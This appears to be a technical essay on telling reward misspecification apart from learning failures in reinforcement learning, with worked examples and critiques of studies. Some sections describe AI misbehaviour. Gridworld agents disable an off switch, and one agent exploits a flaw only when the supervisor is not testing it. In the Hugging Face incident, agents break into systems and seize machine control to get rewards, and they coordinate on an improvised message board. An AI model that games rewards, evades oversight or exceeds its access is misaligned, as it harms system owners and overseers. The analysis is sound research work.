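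Some reward errors are so large that a policy can exploit them while diverging only slightly from the base model. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one useless answer 10,000 points, and the policy raises that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.006, and 99.9% of the answers are as good as before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size grows, some policies get arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones might.

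*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a stronger KL penalty on a reward with a known flaw. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical checklists that add up points for separate items. The checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while a score for appropriate advice, based on criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Raising the penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping the same items so that several had to be right together recovered a third of the lost appropriateness while learning continued. The flaw was also visible before training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers, merely naming a concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

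## Choices that are part reward and part algorithm

A designer may want a KL penalty for its own sake, or only to keep training stable. Several other standard choices are ambiguous in the same way, and the right remedy for a failure depends on whether the designer treats them as part of the reward or part of the algorithm.

One workable test is to ask whether the designer would keep the choice under *exact optimisation*, where a solver always finds the best policy for its objective, with no sampling noise, exploration problems or limits on computing power. If so, the choice is part of the specification. If not, it is a learning aid, and any harm it does is a fault of the training method, even if the algorithm maximised its objective perfectly. The engineer should then look for a less harmful aid before redesigning the reward.

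The KL penalty can be part of the reward or part of the algorithm, depending on whether the designer would still want it with an exact solver. A designer who relies on a learned reward model would keep the penalty, because an exact solver would exploit every error in that model. A designer with a reliable answer checker could drop it.

In a small model, the engineer can run the test by computing the best policy with and without the disputed term and asking the designer which policy is better.

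### Discounting and entropy bonuses

A discount factor sometimes describes the task. If a delivery robot's contract has a 0.1% chance of ending at each step, later rewards are worth less, so the designer would keep a γ of 0.999 even with an exact solver. The engineer may still train with a γ of 0.99, because the extra discounting helps learning by reducing variance. A reward 200 steps away then counts for 13% of its value in training, when it should count for 82%.

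If this robot neglects distant customers, the engineer should compare the returns of its behaviour and the intended behaviour at γ = 0.999. If the intended behaviour has the higher return there but the lower return at 0.99, the extra discounting is responsible. Raising γ fixes this and also shrinks the error from omitting the outer discount factor. The same comparison shows what went wrong in Jueng's grid when the pit gives 9 points, since that pit is the best destination only with discounting.

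An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α is a weight. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective chooses action a with probability

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(R(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(R(b)/\alpha)}$$

Suppose a robot puts each parcel on one of two shelves, earning 1 point for the correct shelf and 0 for the wrong one. With α at 0.2, the best policy still picks the wrong shelf 0.67% of the time, so it misplaces at least one parcel in about 49% of batches of 100. More training does not reduce these errors, because the policy is already optimal for its objective.

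This robot's designer would drop the bonus if the solver were exact, so the engineer can lower α to zero towards the end of training. The designer of a model that suggests names for new shops might keep the bonus even with an exact solver, because if the reward scores each name separately, the solver could suggest the same name every time without it.

Real learners need help with exploration because they can only reinforce what they try. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language-model agents had to decide whether to abandon a familiar action after it failed. When switching was rare in the models' training data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. An entropy bonus is one way to keep a rare action in use until it earns a reward.

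### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DQN's designers clipped Atari rewards to between −1 and 1. This changes the reward, but they did it to help the algorithm learn games whose scores differ greatly in size. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained Double DQN on 57 games and found that, without clipping, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all.

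In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earned 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but clipping reduced both rewards to 1 during training. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, and it averaged 2,711 points. An agent trained on the actual points learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964.

The ghost-hunting agent used Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the value targets and trains the network on targets rescaled by them. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the value estimates stay the same. The rescaling keeps the updates at a manageable size without changing which behaviour earns the most.

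Clipping the reward is a learning aid, because a designer who wants high scores would drop it if the solver were exact. The clipped reward would still count as misspecified under intended-behaviour scoring, and correctly, since the agent trained on it. But the game's own points were a sound reward, so the engineer should replace the clipping without changing the points.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows that Pop-Art can largely replace reward clipping when a single agent is trained to play all 57 Atari games. Without Pop-Art, the median score was about 60% of human performance with clipping and close to 0% without clipping. With Pop-Art, the scores were 110% and 101%, respectively.

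Removing clipping can also lower the score. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on real points learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points at once and took it to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run (8,339 points against 4,870). van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. If so, clipping had been hiding the harm done by discounting.

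An engineer who saw only those two scores might conclude that the clipped reward was the better specification. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes the more modest claim that clipping often works because collecting many rewards, regardless of size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

Later Atari agents, including Agent57, kept the real rewards and compressed the value targets instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Compression can move the distortion from the reward to the estimator. Suppose the agent learns from the square root of each target. A guaranteed 36 points becomes 6, while an even chance of 100 points or nothing averages 5, so the agent takes the 36 points even though the gamble is worth 50 on average.

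### Agents that people interrupt

An operator may need to stop a robot. If being stopped reduces the robot's reward, the robot may learn to prevent it, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) prove in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some learners, such as Q-learning, do not learn to prevent interruptions, and that others, such as Sarsa, can easily be changed so that they don't either.

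The difference comes from their targets. Where Q-learning's target takes the highest estimate in the next state, Sarsa's takes the estimate for the action that follows:

$$y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Sarsa learns the value of the policy the robot actually follows. If the operator freezes the robot in the next state, Sarsa's target includes the low value of standing still there. Q-learning's target still uses the value of the best action in that state, whether or not the robot could carry it out.

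Leike and colleagues included an off-switch problem in their gridworlds. On its way to a goal, the agent crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being frozen for the rest of the episode, unless it first detours to press a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a version in which the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and returns 38.

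These returns are consistent with a reward of 50 for the goal minus 1 per step, so a frozen agent cannot earn more than 0. Over uninterrupted episodes alone, the direct route earns 42 and pressing the button earns 38. Over all episodes, the direct route averages at most 21, so pressing the button is better. Which behaviour earns more under the written reward therefore depends on whether interrupted episodes count.

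Another of the gridworlds has a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the agent's actions are often random, which makes the goal harder to reach. The designer wants the agent to leave both the button and the whisky alone.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four learners on the off-switch problem and a smaller version of the whisky problem, with 15 runs each. Two were versions of Sarsa, and another was an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

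| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, with the action carried out in its target | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, with an action sampled from the policy in its target | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No learner did what the designer wanted in both environments. Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa behaved as they had in Leike and colleagues' experiments. Leike and colleagues suspected that the two differed because Q-learning learns off-policy and Sarsa learns on-policy. But the altered Sarsa also learns on-policy and behaved like Q-learning, which counts against that explanation. Langlois and Everitt prove that, given enough experience of every action in every state, Q-learning and the altered Sarsa both converge to the best policy for a world in which nothing changes the agent's actions.

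In the off-switch grid, the designer would want the robot to plan as if nobody would stop it, even if the solver were exact, so ignoring interruptions is part of the specification. Drunken stumbling is a fact about the world that a good plan should take into account, so ignoring it is an error. The Q-learning update ignores both, so it is right in the off-switch grid and biased in the grid with drunken stumbling, while the reverse is true of ordinary Sarsa.

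An engineer can get both behaviours from Q-learning by choosing which action to record. If the training data contain the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the data should contain the action carried out. This method works only if the change to the action depends solely on the current state and what the policy does there.

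Langlois and Everitt also built an environment whose reward has a known flaw. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality, but a tenth of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

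| Policy | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Honest behaviour earns more reward than Q-learning's policy, so scoring the intended behaviour correctly identifies a learning failure. But a learner that maximises the reward behaves well only while the supervisor is testing it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here despite its low return, because its failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

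### Lucky guesses under outcome rewards

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right, and earns the full right-or-wrong reward, 25% of the time. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that the estimator then makes matters worse. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and a group contains n₊ right and n₋ wrong answers, GRPO's advantages are

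$$A^{+} = \sqrt{n_-/n_+} \qquad\qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$$

A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. If that single answer was a guess, training reinforces the guess strongly.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −n₊/n₋. They used several estimators to train a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice tests, unlike MATH-500.

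| Estimator | SAT-Math | AQuA | MATH-500 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.62% | 29.53% | 56.60% | 34.24% |
| RLOO | 67.19% | 30.71% | 55.80% | 34.75% |
| DAPO | 71.88% | 36.22% | 55.40% | 36.27% |
| SignBalance | 71.88% | 35.43% | 53.60% | 36.61% |

SignBalance did better than GRPO on tasks where guessing is easy and worse on MATH-500, which fits the theory. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its average lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0.

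Other parts of the evidence fit less well. DAPO nearly matched SignBalance even though it normally keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and RLOO barely beat GRPO even though it drops that division. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the 6-point gain may come from only four questions. Wang, Basu and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same eight tests.

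The answers to the training problems are mostly numbers and expressions, so the models had little chance to earn rewards by guessing letters. Wang, Basu and colleagues reply that 56% of the training answers come from small sets, such as the integers from −10 to 10. But always giving the most common answer, "2", would be right only 2.7% of the time. They also claim that picking at random from the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but a random pick cannot score higher than always giving the most common answer. The 20.6% appears to be the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten, so a random pick would score about 2%.

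SignBalance cannot distinguish guesses from reasoned answers either. Its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(n₊/n₋), so within a group the two updates point in the same direction. SignBalance only changes the weight of each question, giving hard questions less weight than GRPO does and easy ones more.

That change can still matter. Suppose three quarters of the questions are tricky. Reasoning is right 5% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest, while guessing is right 25% of the time on both. If the model reasons in half its answers and guesses in the others, the average advantage of reasoning over guessing in large groups is as follows.

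| Estimator | Tricky questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −0.40 | +1.30 | +0.03 |
| GRPO | −0.56 | +1.31 | −0.09 |
| SignBalance | −0.24 | +1.53 | +0.21 |

The reward slightly favours reasoning, and so does RLOO, which is unbiased, but GRPO pushes the model towards guessing. The estimator can therefore be at fault, but only when the two habits earn nearly the same reward. If 60% of the questions were tricky instead of 75%, GRPO would also push the model towards reasoning.

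The opposing view is that the reward depends only on the answer, not on the reasoning behind it. Guessing earns more reward on the tricky questions, so an exact solver that could recognise them would guess. A designer who cares only about right answers would accept this and keep the outcome reward. But if the designer wants sound reasoning, the reward is misspecified, and changing the estimator will not fix it.

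An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by training with RLOO on the outcome reward, and again on a reward that also requires a valid derivation. If switching to RLOO is enough to stop the guessing, GRPO's weighting caused it, but if the guessing stops only with the stricter reward, the outcome reward caused it.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Some developers reward each step of a model's reasoning, using a *process reward model* to score the steps. The usual objective is the sum of these scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calls this summation the main cause of reward hacking with such models and proposes using the lowest score instead. The paper describes the change as a new way of assigning credit, which sounds like a repair to the estimator, but it also changes which answers are best, as some invented scores show.

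| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | Four steps at 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Padded answer with an error | Nine steps at 0.6, one at −0.5 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you." | One step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the sum, an exact solver would prefer the padded answer to the correct one. A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, so a designer might well keep the minimum even with exact optimisation. This makes the choice part of the reward specification.

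When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the score reached 49.3%. Cheng and colleagues also tried four advantage estimators with the minimum, on a different Qwen model and with some checked answers added to the reward. All four performed similarly for the first 150 steps, so the objective seems to have mattered more than the estimator.

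The paper describes three behaviours as reward hacking, but their causes differ. When the objective was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write planning steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. Summing contributed to this by letting high-scoring steps make up for bad ones.

In another case, a faulty baseline led the model to put its whole answer into one enormous step. The baseline subtracted an average step score once per step, so it took more from answers with more steps. If the average is 0.1, an answer with a total reward of 1 keeps 0.9 if it has one step and 0.5 if it has five. Both answers have the same reward, so the preference for fewer steps is estimator bias. Cheng and colleagues removed it with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

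The third behaviour appeared around step 270 even with the minimum. The model began to write things like "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward model scores text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without information about whether a solution would follow. The reward model caused this behaviour, and changing the objective had only delayed it. Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the best average score to 53.3%.

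## What a wrong diagnosis does to reward design and safety research

Engineers who mistake a learning failure for a bad reward tend to edit the reward until the agent behaves as intended. The edited reward suits the faulty algorithm and may stop working when someone repairs or replaces that algorithm. Engineers who mistake a bad reward for a learning failure improve the algorithm and leave the reward unchanged, so the agent optimises the bad reward more effectively.

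### A patch that fails when the learner improves

The warehouse robot's value network cannot distinguish the corridor from four dead ends, so its one-step estimate for turning right is 1.8. The robot therefore parks for 4 points, although delivery returns 9. The designer decides that the delivery reward is too far away and adds 3 points for entering the corridor. The estimate for turning right rises to 4.8, and the robot starts delivering.

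Suppose the robot can also reverse out of the corridor. Delivering from there earns 10 at once. Reversing leads back to the junction, which the robot values at 4.8, so reversing seems to be worth 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32 and the robot delivers. Later an engineer repairs the value network. The junction's estimated value rises to 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, which makes reversing worth 10.8, and the robot now goes in and out of the corridor collecting the bonus. The returns confirm that it has learned the written reward correctly:

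$$R_{\text{loop}} = 3\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) \approx 15.8 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{deliver}} = 3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$$

The old network's error had hidden the loophole. An engineer who compared the two networks under this reward would probably blame the new one, so a patched reward can also make the result of an estimator swap misleading.

A safer patch uses a kind of extra reward that Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Each state gets a number Φ, called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is 3.33 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else, entering still earns 3 points, but leaving loses 3.33. A trip in and out adds 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0, and delivery returns 9, as it did originally. The faulty network now estimates 4.2 for turning right, just above the 4 for parking, so the robot delivers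 with either network.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a reward function chosen for one learning set-up carries over to another. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry.

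Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. For the slower deep-learning algorithms, they used 107 functions that experts had written.

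They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change of set-up | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
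| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that only about 53.5% of pairs keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. Some individual differences were very large. In 30 further runs per algorithm, one reward function's average cumulative score was at least 94,790 with Double DQN and at most 59,114 with A2C (90% bounds).

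The low correlations probably exaggerate the problem. If many reward functions work about equally well, their order depends largely on noise, and there is still a lot of noise with only ten runs per function. The ranking also includes score earned during training, so it penalises a sound reward that the agent learns from slowly. Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, as it did with the 9-point pit in Jueng's grid, so the discount-factor rows reflect a change in the objective as well as in the learner. But the learning-rate row doesn't have that problem, and its τ is still only 0.11. Repeated trials of the extreme cases also confirmed that the same reward can succeed in one set-up and fail in another.

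PPO and A2C were the only two algorithms that shared a best reward function, and it was the true score itself.

### What thirty practitioners did

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could on this task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

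Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward function did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with Double DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

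The definition ignores the algorithm each participant used, so it also counts people who simply made a poor final choice. The percentage therefore shows that final choices often transferred badly, but not that this was always because participants were compensating for a particular algorithm.

In the hardest layouts, where food and water are in opposite corners, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong. Most had ranked the states by how good each one was, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water drinking forever, even though the values look sensible.

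When the food is nine steps away, an agent on a lucky trip walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for about ten steps (10 × 1) and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1). This earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns at least 0.17 per step, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

Someone who watched this agent starve beside the water might blame poor exploration and switch to a stronger algorithm, which would keep the agent at the water more reliably. Comparing the returns of the two behaviours would have shown that the reward was the cause before anyone spent more on training.

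### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

The same two errors can meet in one reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, ten of them in detail. They propose eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward:

- It includes hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, without a guarantee that they are safe.
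- It ranks two trips differently from the way people would.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It pays for a bad habit that trained agents show.

The other four are warnings: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, design by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

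The third check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip returns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway returns −50, and parking returns 0. Driving and parking are equally good when the chance of success p satisfies

$$100p - 50(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac13$$

Out of three trips, one then succeeds and two end in a collision after 5 kilometres, which averages one collision per 10 kilometres. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one of the nine was for a racing video game.

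A designer may have a practical reason for such leniency. In the example, requiring fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres would mean a return of about −1 million for a crash. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so it would quickly learn to stay parked. It might never discover that good driving gets a return above 0, which would be a learning failure. Cutting the penalty gets the car moving, but it also makes reckless driving acceptable for every agent later trained on that reward. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy instead, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

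Knox and colleagues don't show that the lenient rewards arose this way, but the design process makes it plausible. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than they trained the test versions, so the final run optimises the reward harder than any test did.

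Only three of eight detailed papers that added hints to the reward reported the return, so readers of the other five could not tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the sanity checks are hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests generating critical traffic situations automatically as a first step. However, comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few sums, and seven of nine rewards failed that check.

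### When the best training reward is not the objective

Some researchers deliberately train on a reward that differs from what they want. Booth and colleagues trace this approach to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who asked in 2009 where rewards come from and judged each reward function by how well the resulting agent performed. If M is the designer's true measure and D the learning set-up, the *optimal reward* is

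$$r^*_D = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[M(\pi_{r,D})\big]$$

where π with the subscripts r and D is the policy that the set-up learns from reward r. In a version of the hunger task that never ends, the best reward Singh, Lewis and Barto found gave 1 point for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Nobody wants the agent to be thirsty. The reward was good because of what that learner did with it.

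This view is right about limited learners. If an agent cannot plan far enough ahead to find the food, a small reward for drinking may get it there, and refusing on principle to add one would produce a worse agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues, makes the related suggestion that rewards learned from data be treated as aids to learning instead of specifications to optimise.

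The dependence on D is also the approach's main limitation. If M can be written as a reward, no other reward can give an exact solver a higher M. As a learner gets closer to exact optimisation, the reason to use a reward other than M disappears, and any harm from the difference becomes more likely. For example, the corridor bonus was close to optimal for the robot with the muddled network but ruinous once the network was repaired.

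Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two versions of the reward, one to specify the task and one to be treated as a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate. A designer who does this should record both versions, along with the algorithm, discount factor, network and training length for which the second was chosen. The designer should then test again under M after every change to the learner.

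### Do studies of specification gaming show high written reward?

Specification gaming requires high written reward, so a study that claims to have found it should report that reward. Pan and colleagues mostly do. As their networks grew, the agents often earned more written reward and less true reward. In those cases, the smaller network's policy can serve as the reference behaviour. It earns more true reward but less written reward than the larger network's policy, so the written reward ranks the two policies wrongly, however the agents learned them. A learning failure alone would have lowered the larger network's written reward.

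The pattern also appeared with more than one algorithm. Pan and colleagues used PPO for the traffic and epidemic simulations and SAC for one in which the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The tasks differ too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, but a peculiarity of PPO is unlikely to explain all the cases.

Two of their other tests are less clear. When they let the traffic agent control its cars more precisely, the written reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect. A reward that scores a better and a worse policy equally is still misspecified, but it does not explain why the agent learned the worse one. The algorithm's own tendencies may be the reason. Training the same agents on the true reward, which Pan and colleagues do not describe doing, would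 show whether extra precision is harmless once the reward is right.

Whether the insulin case counts as a failure depends on whose objective is the true one. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cares only about the risk would prefer the larger networks.

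A positive correlation between the written and true rewards does not rule out misspecification. The two were positively correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' environments, and some agents in those environments still exploited the difference.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares individual answers from models trained by reinforcement learning with those from models trained on example answers. In some settings, the gains in written reward fell disproportionately on answers that a trusted judge rejected. This is direct evidence that the written reward rewarded bad answers, but it does not show whether another estimator would have learned them as readily.

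*AI Finds A Way* requires more caution. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. They set out to verify that the events happened as described, which is different from measuring the return each behaviour earned. In one story, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. To establish that this was specification gaming, a reader needs to know that the written reward function gave at least as much reward for imagined success as for real success. The collection also includes only surprising behaviour, so it cannot show how often strange behaviour comes from a bad reward and how often from a faulty learner.

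The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, but its examples include an offline agent that chooses actions missing from its data because the critic wrongly predicts a high value for them. This is clearly a misattribution, because the critic's prediction is not part of the reward function. The robot that tipped over at full speed, for instance, would have earned more reward under the function as written by driving more slowly.

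Bista also correctly lists the problem among the failures of offline learning, and advises readers to find the faulty part before changing the algorithm. But the book's first diagnostic question for reward hacking is whether the reward contains a loophole. A reader who starts from the misplaced example will look for a loophole in a sound reward, and may add a speed penalty that makes the agent drive too slowly once it has a better critic.

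### Training causes in the Hugging Face report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. In an August technical report, OpenAI called this reward hacking and traced it partly to earlier training.

A test score does not by itself update a model, so a flaw in ExploitGym's scoring can explain what there was to gain by cheating but not how the agents had learned to cheat. OpenAI looked for that explanation in the training runs.

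For example, it found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time. Its tools did not allow this, so it gained full control of the machine and changed the time that way. In both cases the written reward gave credit for a method the designers did not want. If an honest solution would have scored no higher, the reward for that task was misspecified by the definition used here.

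OpenAI also claims that these rewards made the model more inclined to cheat and probe its surroundings. It used its models' written reasoning to estimate how common such behaviour was at different points in training, and reports that both cheating and probing became more frequent. Reinforcement of bad behaviour would produce this pattern. But a model might also probe more often because it is becoming more capable and persistent, and a learning algorithm whose estimator gives extra weight to rare successes could amplify a few lucky exploits. OpenAI's discussion of these causes doesn't describe retraining a model with the loopholes closed or comparing estimators.

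OpenAI explains the agents' use of an improvised message board differently. It believes the habit began when the agents generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, and that training then reinforced it. If so, closing the loopholes in individual tasks would not remove the habit's original source.

Some of the report's evidence comes from changing the conditions. The tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Longer reasoning made agents more likely to join the message board. Task difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These comparisons show what triggered the behaviour in a finished model, which is useful for preventing it, but they don't show what caused it in training.

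The outside review had a narrower purpose. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the scope as June 26 to July 13. Both periods centre on the incident and presumably leave out most of the training that preceded it.

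OpenAI now has an evaluation for attacks on infrastructure, so it could test its explanation directly. It could retrain an earlier version of the model with the exploited tasks repaired or removed and the algorithm unchanged, then run the evaluation on the result. A large fall in attacks would support the reward explanation. If the rate barely changed, repairing the graders alone would not have solved the problem. Mistaking bad rewards for a weak algorithm would be worse than repairing only the graders, because a stronger optimiser would find more of the same exploits.

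*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) handles a similar claim well. It suggests that language models learn to guess and check because the reward depends only on the final answer, so a guess is better than giving up and as good as a derivation. It calls this explanation a conjecture, says it does not claim causality, and proposes a controlled training experiment as the next step.

### What to report before blaming the reward

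A paper or incident report that names reward misspecification as the cause should state:

- the complete written reward, with its discount factor, penalties, clipping and rules for ending an episode, and separately the measure of what the designer wanted
- the written return of the unwanted behaviour and of the intended behaviour under the same conditions, with the number of episodes and the spread
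- the algorithm and estimator, and whether anyone adjusted the reward after watching that algorithm learn
- the result of retraining with a trusted reward or with the loophole closed, and the number of runs
- whether the behaviour survived a change of estimator
- which of these tests nobody ran, in which case the report should call the cause a hypothesis
- for an incident, which training runs and dates the investigators could examine, and who set those limits
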